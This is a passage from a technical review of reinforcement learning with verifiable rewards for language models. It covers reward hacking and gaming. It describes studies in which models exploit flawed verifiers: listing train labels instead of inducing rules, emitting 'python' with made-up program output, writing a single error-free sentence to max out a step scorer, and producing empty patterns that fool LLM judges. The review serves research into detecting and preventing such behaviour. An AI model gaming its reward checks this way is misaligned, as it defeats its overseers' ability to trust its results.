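For each test instance, they drew 256 samples and recorded whether any was right (pass@256) and whether the most common answer was right (majority vote).

### Scheduling improved, probably for real

With the answer-only reward, majority-vote accuracy on the count rose from about 0.24 to 0.68. On the exact sequence, majority-vote accuracy rose from 0.004 to about 0.34, and pass@256 rose from 0.14 to 0.64. The base model's pass@256 on the count was already close to 1, but there are at most 16 possible counts, so guessing could produce that score.

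The improvement on sequences is good evidence that the model learned something better than guessing. The reward depended only on the count, so a model that had merely learned to estimate counts from the look of the table would not be expected to start listing the right activities. The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar table sizes. Rewarding the sequence directly helped further, raising majority-vote sequence accuracy to 0.72 with the exact reward and 0.71 with the prefix reward.

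It is less clear whether the models were following the earliest-finish procedure. Their responses often began with a list of activities labeled as sorted by finish time. That list was exactly right in 0.4% of the answer-only model's responses and about 2% of the sequence-rewarded models' responses. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does not reliably determine the schedule.

They may be right, but their measure counts a list as wrong even if only two activities are swapped. In the example above, a model that swapped the last two activities would write 5, 1, 2, 4, 3. Applying the selection step to this list still gives 5, 2, 4, because activity 3 overlaps an activity already chosen and is dropped either way. Alam and Rastogi also measured the longest block of the written list that was in the correct order, which averaged 52% of the list for the exact-sequence model and 25% for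 the base model. A 16-row list with only its eighth and ninth rows swapped would score 44% on that measure, so many of the lists counted as wrong could have been nearly right. A better test would apply the selection step to each written list and check whether it produces the model's own schedule.

### Rewarding the sorting alone

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only sorting, the first step of the procedure, accuracy on both the count and the sequence fell to nearly zero. Nothing in the reward depended on the schedule, and the model submitted the whole sorted list as its schedule, including the entries that overlapped.

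Surprisingly, the damage was hard to undo. Switching to the answer-only reward after 10 updates let the model recover. After 20 updates recovery was much harder, and after 30 the model failed to improve even on the training puzzles. This is probably because a model that always submits every activity gets all its attempts wrong, and GRPO gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group is wrong.

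An equal mix of answer, sequence and sorting rewards brought accuracy back to the level of the sequence-rewarded models, but it didn't improve sorting on the test puzzles.

Rewarding intermediate steps can work when the reward depends on what each step contributes. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles, using a solver to check each deduction. A deduction earned credit if it followed from the clues but not from the model's earlier deductions alone, so a model couldn't earn more by repeating itself. The reward also covered the final solution. On ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, this method beat the best answer-only training by up to 15.4 percentage points.

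### LIS improved mainly in its final number

On LIS, by contrast, the model trained with the answer-only reward stopped writing a trace within a few updates and gave only its final answer. Its majority-vote accuracy on the length rose above the base model's, but its accuracy on the exact sequence remained poor.

The small format reward kept the responses long but didn't make them more accurate. Nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model didn't work through the code step by step to get its answer. The model with almost no trace and the model with a long one reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the long trace contributed little.

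Majority-vote accuracy on the sequence rose from about 0.08 to 0.42 with the exact sequence reward and 0.40 with the prefix one. Accuracy on the length rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and 0.70, respectively. The answer-only result therefore reflects what the reward favoured at least as much as what a 7-billion-parameter model can learn.

This fits *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), which shows theoretically that RLVR reinforces an intermediate step only to the extent that the step makes passing the verifier more likely. If a quick estimate of the length is right about as often as a long, error-prone calculation, the reward does little to reinforce calculating. This is a guess about why the two puzzles came out differently, because Alam and Rastogi didn't measure how often a quick estimate would succeed on each one.

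They repeated the answer-only experiments with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its majority-vote accuracy was higher than Qwen's on both puzzles, but training changed it in much the same way, so the contrast between the puzzles isn't unique to Qwen.

### Do predictable answers show a shortcut?

Alam and Rastogi also tried to find out what the LIS models were doing. They fitted a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) to predict each model's answer from features of the input list, such as its length, its range, the share of steps that go up and the longest run of rises. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer.

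R² rose from −0.002 for the base model to 0.74 after training with the answer-only reward, 0.78 with the exact-sequence reward, 0.84 with the prefix reward and 0.87 with the format bonus. Alam and Rastogi suggest that RLVR amplified systematic heuristics.

This inference is weak, because a model that solved LIS perfectly would probably look predictable too. One group of features comes from patience sorting, a standard method for computing the LIS that keeps a list of "tails". Each new number replaces the first tail that is at least as large, or goes on the end if there isn't one. In the example, the list goes from [797] to [476] to [335], then to [335, 452], and finally to [335, 452, 606]. The final number of tails is the length of the LIS.

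The appendix describes these features as avoiding direct leakage of the LIS length, because they leave out the number of tails. But they include the tails' mean, standard deviation, interquartile range and slope (the average rise from one tail to the next, from a fitted line). For *L* evenly spaced tails,

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{slope}} = \sqrt{\frac{L^2-1}{12}}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 111.0 and the slope is 135.5. Solving for *L* gives 3.01, and the true length is 3. A random forest can learn a rough version of this formula from enough examples. Other features are the lengths found by searches that keep only two or three candidate sequences at a time. On lists of at most 16 numbers, those searches should often find the true length.

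The comparison with the base model has a separate problem, because the forest predicts individual samples from the list alone and so can't predict variation between samples for the same list. Training made the answers much more consistent, which would raise R² whether the model had learned a crude rule or the correct procedure. The models trained on sequences were also more predictable than the answer-only model even though they found the right rows more often, which is the reverse of what you would expect if predictability were a sign of shortcuts.

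A useful control would be to fit the same forest to the true LIS lengths. If it predicted those equally well, the regression would not be evidence of a shortcut. A better test would use lists where the crude rules and the true length disagree, as HANS did for word overlap. Without these tests, the case for a shortcut on LIS rests on the gap between lengths and sequences and on the disappearance of the trace. These are reasonable evidence that the answer-only model wasn't carrying out the full procedure, but they don't show what it did instead.

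### When training does produce the procedure

Other experiments with correct verifiers suggest that the choice of training problems matters a great deal. (Flawed verifiers raise different issues, as in the rule-induction tasks of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026).)

The clearest positive result comes from Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, rewarding only the final answer and its format. A model trained only on problems of difficulty 15 scored 52.9% on new problems of that difficulty. A model trained on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 scored 96.2%, and one trained on difficulties 1 to 10 scored 91.6%, though it had never trained on problems as hard as those in the test.

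They also trained a model on a version in which the relevant variables form a single chain. The natural procedure is to trace the chain back from the variable to be found, then compute the values forwards. A language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed this procedure. The sample excluded wrong answers, and Qwen may have learned the procedure in pretraining, but answer-only training didn't replace it with a shortcut.

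Their theory helps explain why easy problems matter. It concerns a simpler puzzle with two chains of links, in which the model has to name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Suppose a model picks the right next link half the time. It will correctly follow a two-link chain 25% of the time, but a fifteen-link chain only about 0.003% of the time. On the long chain, nearly all its correct answers come from reaching the right end by chance, so the reward carries almost no information about whether its steps were good. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer trained with enough short chains learns to follow chains of any length reliably, step by step. Without short chains, the model barely changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with chain length.

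*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a controlled task, reinforcement learning increased the use of valid new strategies and kept invalid steps rare. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts preserved many more invalid steps, because an attempt can succeed despite containing one.

A model can also use the right procedure on familiar problems and abandon it on harder ones. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function on strings of digits and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For example, if the function takes the difference between each digit and the next, wrapping around at the end, then 1426 and 2537 both give 3245. A model can work backwards from the output or guess whole strings and check them.

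After RLVR, the model got about 91% of these problems right, and a language-model judge classified 85% of its traces as working backwards. On three harder test sets, the share of traces classified this way fell below 50%. On the hardest set, where input and output had different lengths, accuracy was 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying strings in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

Pang and Wang then trained on a mix in which half the problems had a single solution, such as undoing "reverse the string and add 1 to each digit". These problems were less like the tests and not inherently harder, but guessing almost never works on them. On the hardest set, the share of traces that worked backwards rose from 48% to 92%. Accuracy rose only from 6% to 25%, partly because the models still made arithmetic errors. Two further runs gave similar results, and adding more functions with multiple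 solutions didn't help. Training on problems where guessing almost never works therefore brought back the procedure, much as expected from the worked example with slips and shortcuts, but the models still carried it out poorly.

Even with an exact verifier, reinforcement learning may change a model's habits without improving its answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, asked a 4-billion-parameter model to find a set of facts that forced an access-control decision and included none that could be left out. A simple algorithm does this by removing facts one at a time and checking whether the rest are still enough. After reinforcement learning, the model stopped experimenting with altered requests and spent all its turns on these checks, but its accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 3 points. The run lasted only 25 updates, so it is weak evidence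 about the effects of longer training.

### Better answers with worse traces

The strictest check of reasoning traces uses mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to imitate A*, a standard search algorithm, by writing out each step of the search and then a path. A program replayed every step and rejected the trace if any step was illegal. The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on the path.

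On mazes with loops, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Mazes solved with a valid trace therefore fell from about 46% of the total to 39%, so the extra successes didn't come from following A* more reliably.

On mazes without loops, correct paths rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share with valid traces rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. The algorithm and the kind of reward were the same for both kinds of maze, so answer-only training doesn't inevitably degrade the procedure. One illegal step invalidates a long trace, and an invalid trace may still have helped the model find the path. But scores improved on both kinds of maze, so someone who looked only at them couldn't have known that the models had drifted away from A* on one.

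## Training with planted cues and flawed checkers

Alam and Rastogi had to guess which shortcut, if any, their LIS model had learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the shortcut themselves. They plant a cue in the training questions or an error in the verifier, train a model, and see whether the model comes to depend on it. Because they know what they planted, they can remove or reverse it at test time. They also train a second model without it to see which behaviors would have appeared anyway.

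When a cue is planted in the questions, a model still earns reward only for correct answers. An error in the verifier gives the model a stronger incentive to exploit it, because the verifier can then reward wrong answers.

### How verifiers go wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that earn reward and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that don't. On average, a wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is

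$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a verifier rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so *J*, the difference, is 0.7. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so it still favors right answers on average. According to the theory reviewed in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, learning slows as *J* shrinks, stops at zero (where the reward is unrelated to correctness) and goes backwards below zero. Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% after normal training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which the theory doesn't predict.

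The formula assumes that errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the question or response, such as a keyword. Only systematic errors have a trigger that the model can learn to produce. If it does, the verifier's error rate changes during training.

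Many of the errors that real verifiers make are systematic. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, as 1/2 can be written as 0.5, so any rejection was a mistake. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Language models used as verifiers tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rewarded 33.6% of wrong answers on the same 500 MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

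### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks too little. Each task describes several trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A model could instead copy the labels from the prompt and write "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A verifier that only checks whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will accept both.

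To tell the rule from the list, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time after renaming the objects, so that train0 became t1 and its car became c1, while the colours stayed the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. This test works on closed models because it needs only the model's final output, unlike methods that detect a planted hint by cutting the trace short.

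The test catches only answers that rely on names. A model could also describe each eastbound train by its full set of features and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it also just lists the trains.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Hardest tier solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
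|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Presumably not | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |
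| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5-nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. The tier-by-tier counts for GPT-5-mini at high effort add up to 83, but the paper's text gives 84.

No model without RLVR took the shortcut, including several not shown here. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison can't establish that, because the two groups also differ in capability. The models without RLVR are mostly older or smaller, and they wrote much less. GPT-4o used about 0.3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, while GPT-5-mini at high effort used 13.1 million. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, and an invalid program can't pass either check. Lower ability doesn't explain the pattern by itself, though, since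 GPT-5-nano found fewer real rules than the chat version of GPT-5 yet listed labels far more often.

GPT-5-mini offers a better comparison because it was run at three levels of reasoning effort. Its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as effort increased. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding ways to exploit the verifier. But the model also solved about 250 more tasks with a real rule at high effort than at low effort, so the extra effort mainly produced more real rules. A model that thinks for longer may also be more likely to notice that its best rule fails on some train, and then fall back on a list that can't fail.

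Some lists were worded as rules. On one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, then listed the cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked for a rule, and a model merely following the requested format would write the same thing.

They dealt with part of the capability problem by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, changing only the verifier between runs. The first copy earned reward for labelling the original trains correctly, and the second for labelling the renamed trains correctly. In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed trains rose together until about update 250. After that, the score on the original trains kept climbing while the score on the renamed trains levelled off, and by update 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out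 of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

Differences in capability can't explain this result, since both copies started out the same. The result is good evidence that a verifier with this flaw can teach a model to list labels, but weaker evidence about GPT-5-mini, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what that model's verifiers accepted. The flaw in the verifier seems to matter more than the use of RLVR. The second run also used RLVR and produced no gap, and the released Olmo 3 7B, which its developers trained with RLVR on other problems, never listed labels.

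### Rewarding a word regardless of the answer

Egashira and colleagues used a task in which a program can always compute the truth, namely sums of several decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo 3 7B with a variant of GRPO while adding one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier. Here is how often the trained models got new sums right on a single attempt:

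| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

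Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% under the same sampling settings, so rewarding "python" removed most of the ability they started with.

The two words had such different effects because the models adopted the kind of response in which each word normally appears, rather than just inserting the word into an ordinary solution. With "Certainly", a typical response opened with the word and then did the arithmetic correctly. Soon almost every response earned reward, so the groups contained few differences to learn from and accuracy stalled. With "python", the models wrote a short program followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

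To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of responses that contain the phrase, and *A*\* is the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose half of the responses to a question are right, but three-quarters of those with the phrase are right. The phrase then has a conditional advantage of (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.5 on that question. A negative value means responses with the phrase are right less often than the others.

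They then ran about 60 more experiments on Olmo, rewarding a different three-word phrase in each. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
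| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in correct working, so the model used them more and still did much of the arithmetic correctly. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions over and over instead of solving the problem.

"Let me verify" was the exception, because the model learned to solve the sums without it even though writing it guaranteed a reward. Egashira and colleagues explain that rare phrases associated with wrong answers disappear because correct solutions don't contain them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the flawed verifier rewarded every response that contained the phrase. With only one run per phrase, chance early in training may also have mattered. The negative conditional advantage doesn't show that checking is harmful, because the model may have tended to write the phrase when a calculation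 had already gone wrong.

The results also depended on how reliably the verifier rewarded a trigger. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. When the verifier accepted these answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

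Gupta and Joshi attribute this last result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated assuming a perfect verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger earns reward. A more likely reason is that a correct sum always earns reward. Once a model gets more than half of its sums right, doing the arithmetic earns more reward than using a word that works half the time. Qwen was never far from that point. Before any training, it got 53.3% right when the experimenters sampled its responses more conservatively. As in the earlier worked example, training favors the sound method if the model can learn to carry it out reliably enough.

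A trigger also has no effect if the model never produces it. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so its run looked just like one with a perfect verifier.

False negatives did less damage. When the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and Olmo got past the language detector with repetitive text. Both then learned to do the sums. A verifier's overall error rate also didn't reliably predict how much harm it did. A verifier that accepts near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, makes fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepts them on both sides. Yet it led to worse results, especially for Olmo, presumably because it pushed the model to guess consistently high or low.

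Using a perfect verifier for one update in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second update. In most of these runs, the model still produced the trigger, but along with correct arithmetic.

The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo. However, they come from one narrow task in which the trigger is a single fixed string, and a flaw in a real verifier may be harder for a model to find.

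### Cues that prompt a needless search

A model can also learn a shortcut when the verifier rewards only right answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, and a search usually helped to answer them. The other half were mathematical. In one run, every factual question began with the tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", which contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

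The same tag also caused needless searches on mathematics questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the search rate rose by 39.2 points, from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it. On harder mathematics questions it rose by 19.9 points. For a model trained without the tag, the rise on GSM8K was only 1.4 points. The extra searches had little effect on GSM8K accuracy, which was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed them. The tag "[REFERENCE]" and an instruction to put the answer between "answer" markers also caused extra searches.

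Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the "answer" instruction that were factual. When all of them were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on the harder mathematics questions by 21.7 points. The effect was 12.1 points when 90% were factual and 11.7 points at 80%, but it vanished at 70% and stayed within about 2 points of zero at 60% and 50%. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, but they tested only one cue, with one short run per setting, so the threshold may well differ elsewhere.

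Yang and colleagues also attached cues that suggested programming, such as "[CODE]", to the mathematics questions, but these caused few extra Python calls on factual questions. One possible reason is that training had barely improved the model's mathematics. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in 30 updates, while its accuracy on mathematics questions stayed between 45% and 50%. Another possible reason is that the programming cues were weaker. Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to separate these explanations. Programming cues on factual questions added at most 3.5 points to the search rate, and search cues on mathematics questions had almost no effect on Python use. In these runs, a cue had a substantial effect on tool use only if the model was getting better at the task it came with and the cue's wording suited the tool.

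Reward could explain the first condition. Searching helped with factual questions, so training reinforced searching and whatever else in the prompt went with it. The model succeeded much less often on the mathematics questions, so training had less to reinforce. But Yang and colleagues compared only two tasks, so they can't rule out that other differences between the tasks explain the result.

Models can learn to exploit a cue even when its meaning is unrelated to the task. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality, with prompts containing cues that correlated with higher or lower ratings. The models exploited even an arbitrary label, A or B. They rated images better than control models did when the cue pointed in the right direction, and worse when the experimenters reversed it. The models probably learned to use the label because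 it helped predict the rating and so raised the reward, whereas a search on a mathematics question usually didn't.

In the same experiments, the models already followed some cues, such as numerical hints, before reinforcement learning. When the cues were unrelated to the ratings in training, the models almost stopped following them.

Yang and colleagues got rid of nearly all the needless searches by changing the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged from the question and each tool call whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. A right answer added 1 to the reward, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5. Searches on mathematics questions fell to 0.3% or less with or without the cue, and accuracy didn't fall. This fixed the planted habit, but fairly directly, because the new reward penalised the same behaviour that the experiment measured. The published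 results for this reward also cover only mathematics questions, so they don't show whether it discouraged useful searches on factual ones.

### Rewards for well-written steps

Rewarding individual reasoning steps may not prevent shortcuts, because a process reward model, the neural network trained to score those steps, can make systematic mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the score from such a model as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%.

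They wanted to know how much of the gain came from style, so they had the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 before training
- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training and rephrasing

Training had added 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of it, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

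Wording alone earned a good deal of reward, but the exact figure of 43% is uncertain. Rephrasing might lower the score of any solution, and the comparison didn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained model. In separate tests on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered scores by only about 0.02 on average, which suggests that this effect is small, although those tests used the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because nearly all the answers were wrong. Rephrasing preserves features such as the number of steps and the general plan of a solution, which a scorer can also overvalue.

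Training produced wording that tests on ordinary solutions didn't contain. Rephrasing those solutions had little effect on their scores, so someone who had tested the scorers only on them would have concluded that the scorers were robust to style.

A second scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for errors, and a solution's reward was the score of its worst step. The model being trained came to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its reward was 1.0, but accuracy fell to zero.

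These results are compatible with Ali and colleagues' success with step-level rewards, which relied on a solver that fluent wording can't influence, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used a learned scorer with no check on the answer. Several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that wording can also mislead language models that judge whole answers. Generic phrases that sound like the start of reasoning can lead these models to accept responses that contain no solution.

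### What decides whether a model learns a cue

A verifier may have many flaws, and a model in training usually exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would exploit first when a language model judged its answers. For each pattern of empty response that might fool the judge, they multiplied two numbers measured before training:

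$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model produces the pattern} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of them was the first pattern the one that the judge accepted most often. In a later pair of runs, the judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the model produced the second several times as often and came to exploit that one. Two further runs had the opposite design, and the model came to exploit the pattern that the judge accepted more often, although it produced that pattern slightly less.

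The main reason for caution about the result is that the original model rarely produced these patterns. It produced one of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. To raise the rates, Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to the examples used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. Without this step, the model exploited none of the flaws within 300 updates. Their formula predicts well which flaw a model will find first when it could find several, but it is less informative about whether a model will find any.

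Exposure also predicts only which pattern the model adopts first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. This happens because GRPO scores each response against its group's average. Early on, most responses fail, so any accepted pattern beats that average. Once the first pattern fills most of the group, the average rises to that pattern's success rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still be reinforced.

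Difficulty also mattered, because exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses to hard problems and about 65% of those to easy ones. A successful trick gets a larger advantage when most other responses fail, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The lists of trains may have a similar explanation, since they were most common on the hardest tasks. If a model can't find the rule in any of its attempts, a list may be the only rewarded response in the group.

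A cue can also spread because it happens to accompany good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a judge that scored open-ended responses, adding a bonus for features such as certain words or self-praise. The model came to exploit the planted preference in six of eight settings. In the three settings where this happened soonest, after 68 to 116 updates, the feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones early in training. In the two where it took longest, 460 and 478 updates, the feature was much more common in bad responses. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced the feature in the two settings without exploitation. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are consistent with the arithmetic experiments, where the phrase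 "add the first" spread along with correct working.

Whether a model learns to rely on a cue in the question depends on how often it meets the cue and how consistently the cue accompanies rewarded behaviour. This fits the sharp drop in needless searches when the "answer" instruction became a less reliable sign of a factual question. It also explains how a model can learn a habit that isn't rewarded in the cases where it does the most harm. The model could learn to search needlessly on mathematics questions without being rewarded for it there, because searching was rewarded on factual questions with the same instruction.

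Most of this evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted, and from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Naturally occurring flaws can be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a set of programming tests that pass some incorrect programs. Those tests inflated the reward in training, but accuracy on other problems was essentially unaffected, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 updates. The tests' errors were specific to particular tasks, so the model had no general trick to learn.

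## Training with random or wrong rewards

By the formula for flawed verifiers, a reward assigned by coin flip has *J* = 0 and should teach a model nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such a reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained with true rewards.

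The model started at 49.4%. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, also gives results for other rewards:

| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | Those with the right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those matching a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin flip | +21.4 |
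| Format only | Any with something in the answer box | +13.8 |

To reward wrong answers, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest this worked because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the model was still rewarded for mostly sound reasoning.

Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed where they were or got worse under the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. The effect also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for true rewards. On AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen model, every reward except the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each set has only 30 questions, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

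### Why a coin flip can change a model

If four responses receive the random rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. GRPO then makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely, whatever they contain. Over many groups, these effects average out to zero for every kind of response. Even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, training doesn't favour correct responses on average, because most of the penalised ones are correct too. So far, this describes a random walk with no preferred direction.

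Shao and colleagues trace the preferred direction to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how far one batch of responses can move the model:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and the trainer records the probability it gave each token, *p*_old.
2. The trainer makes several updates from that batch (eight in these experiments), so the token's current probability, *p*, drifts away from *p*_old.
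3. Before each update, the trainer computes the ratio ρ = *p*/*p*_old.
4. If the response has a positive advantage, it stops pushing the token up once ρ passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops pushing the token down once ρ falls below 0.8.

In symbols, training maximises this quantity for each token, where *A* is the advantage:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

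With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it cancel on average while ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward updates when ρ is above 1.2 and the downward ones when it is below 0.8, so the remaining updates move the probability back towards its old value.

For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and both can apply. For a token at 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token never reaches the upper limit and gets only the upward pull, as does any token above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. Over hundreds of updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it was already very likely to write, whether or not that leads to right answers.

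To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in two ways. They either switched it off or changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update, which keeps ρ at 1. Neither method produced a reliable gain from random rewards. However, the second method also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. With the first, results varied widely between runs and some runs still reached high accuracy, which is roughly what a random walk would produce. Clipping seems to make the gain reliable, but a run can also improve by chance without it.

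### Code that nobody runs

Strengthening a model's habits improves its score only if those habits correlate with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an unusual habit of writing Python programs in its solutions and then writing their output itself, since it could not run code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data contained many solutions of this kind.

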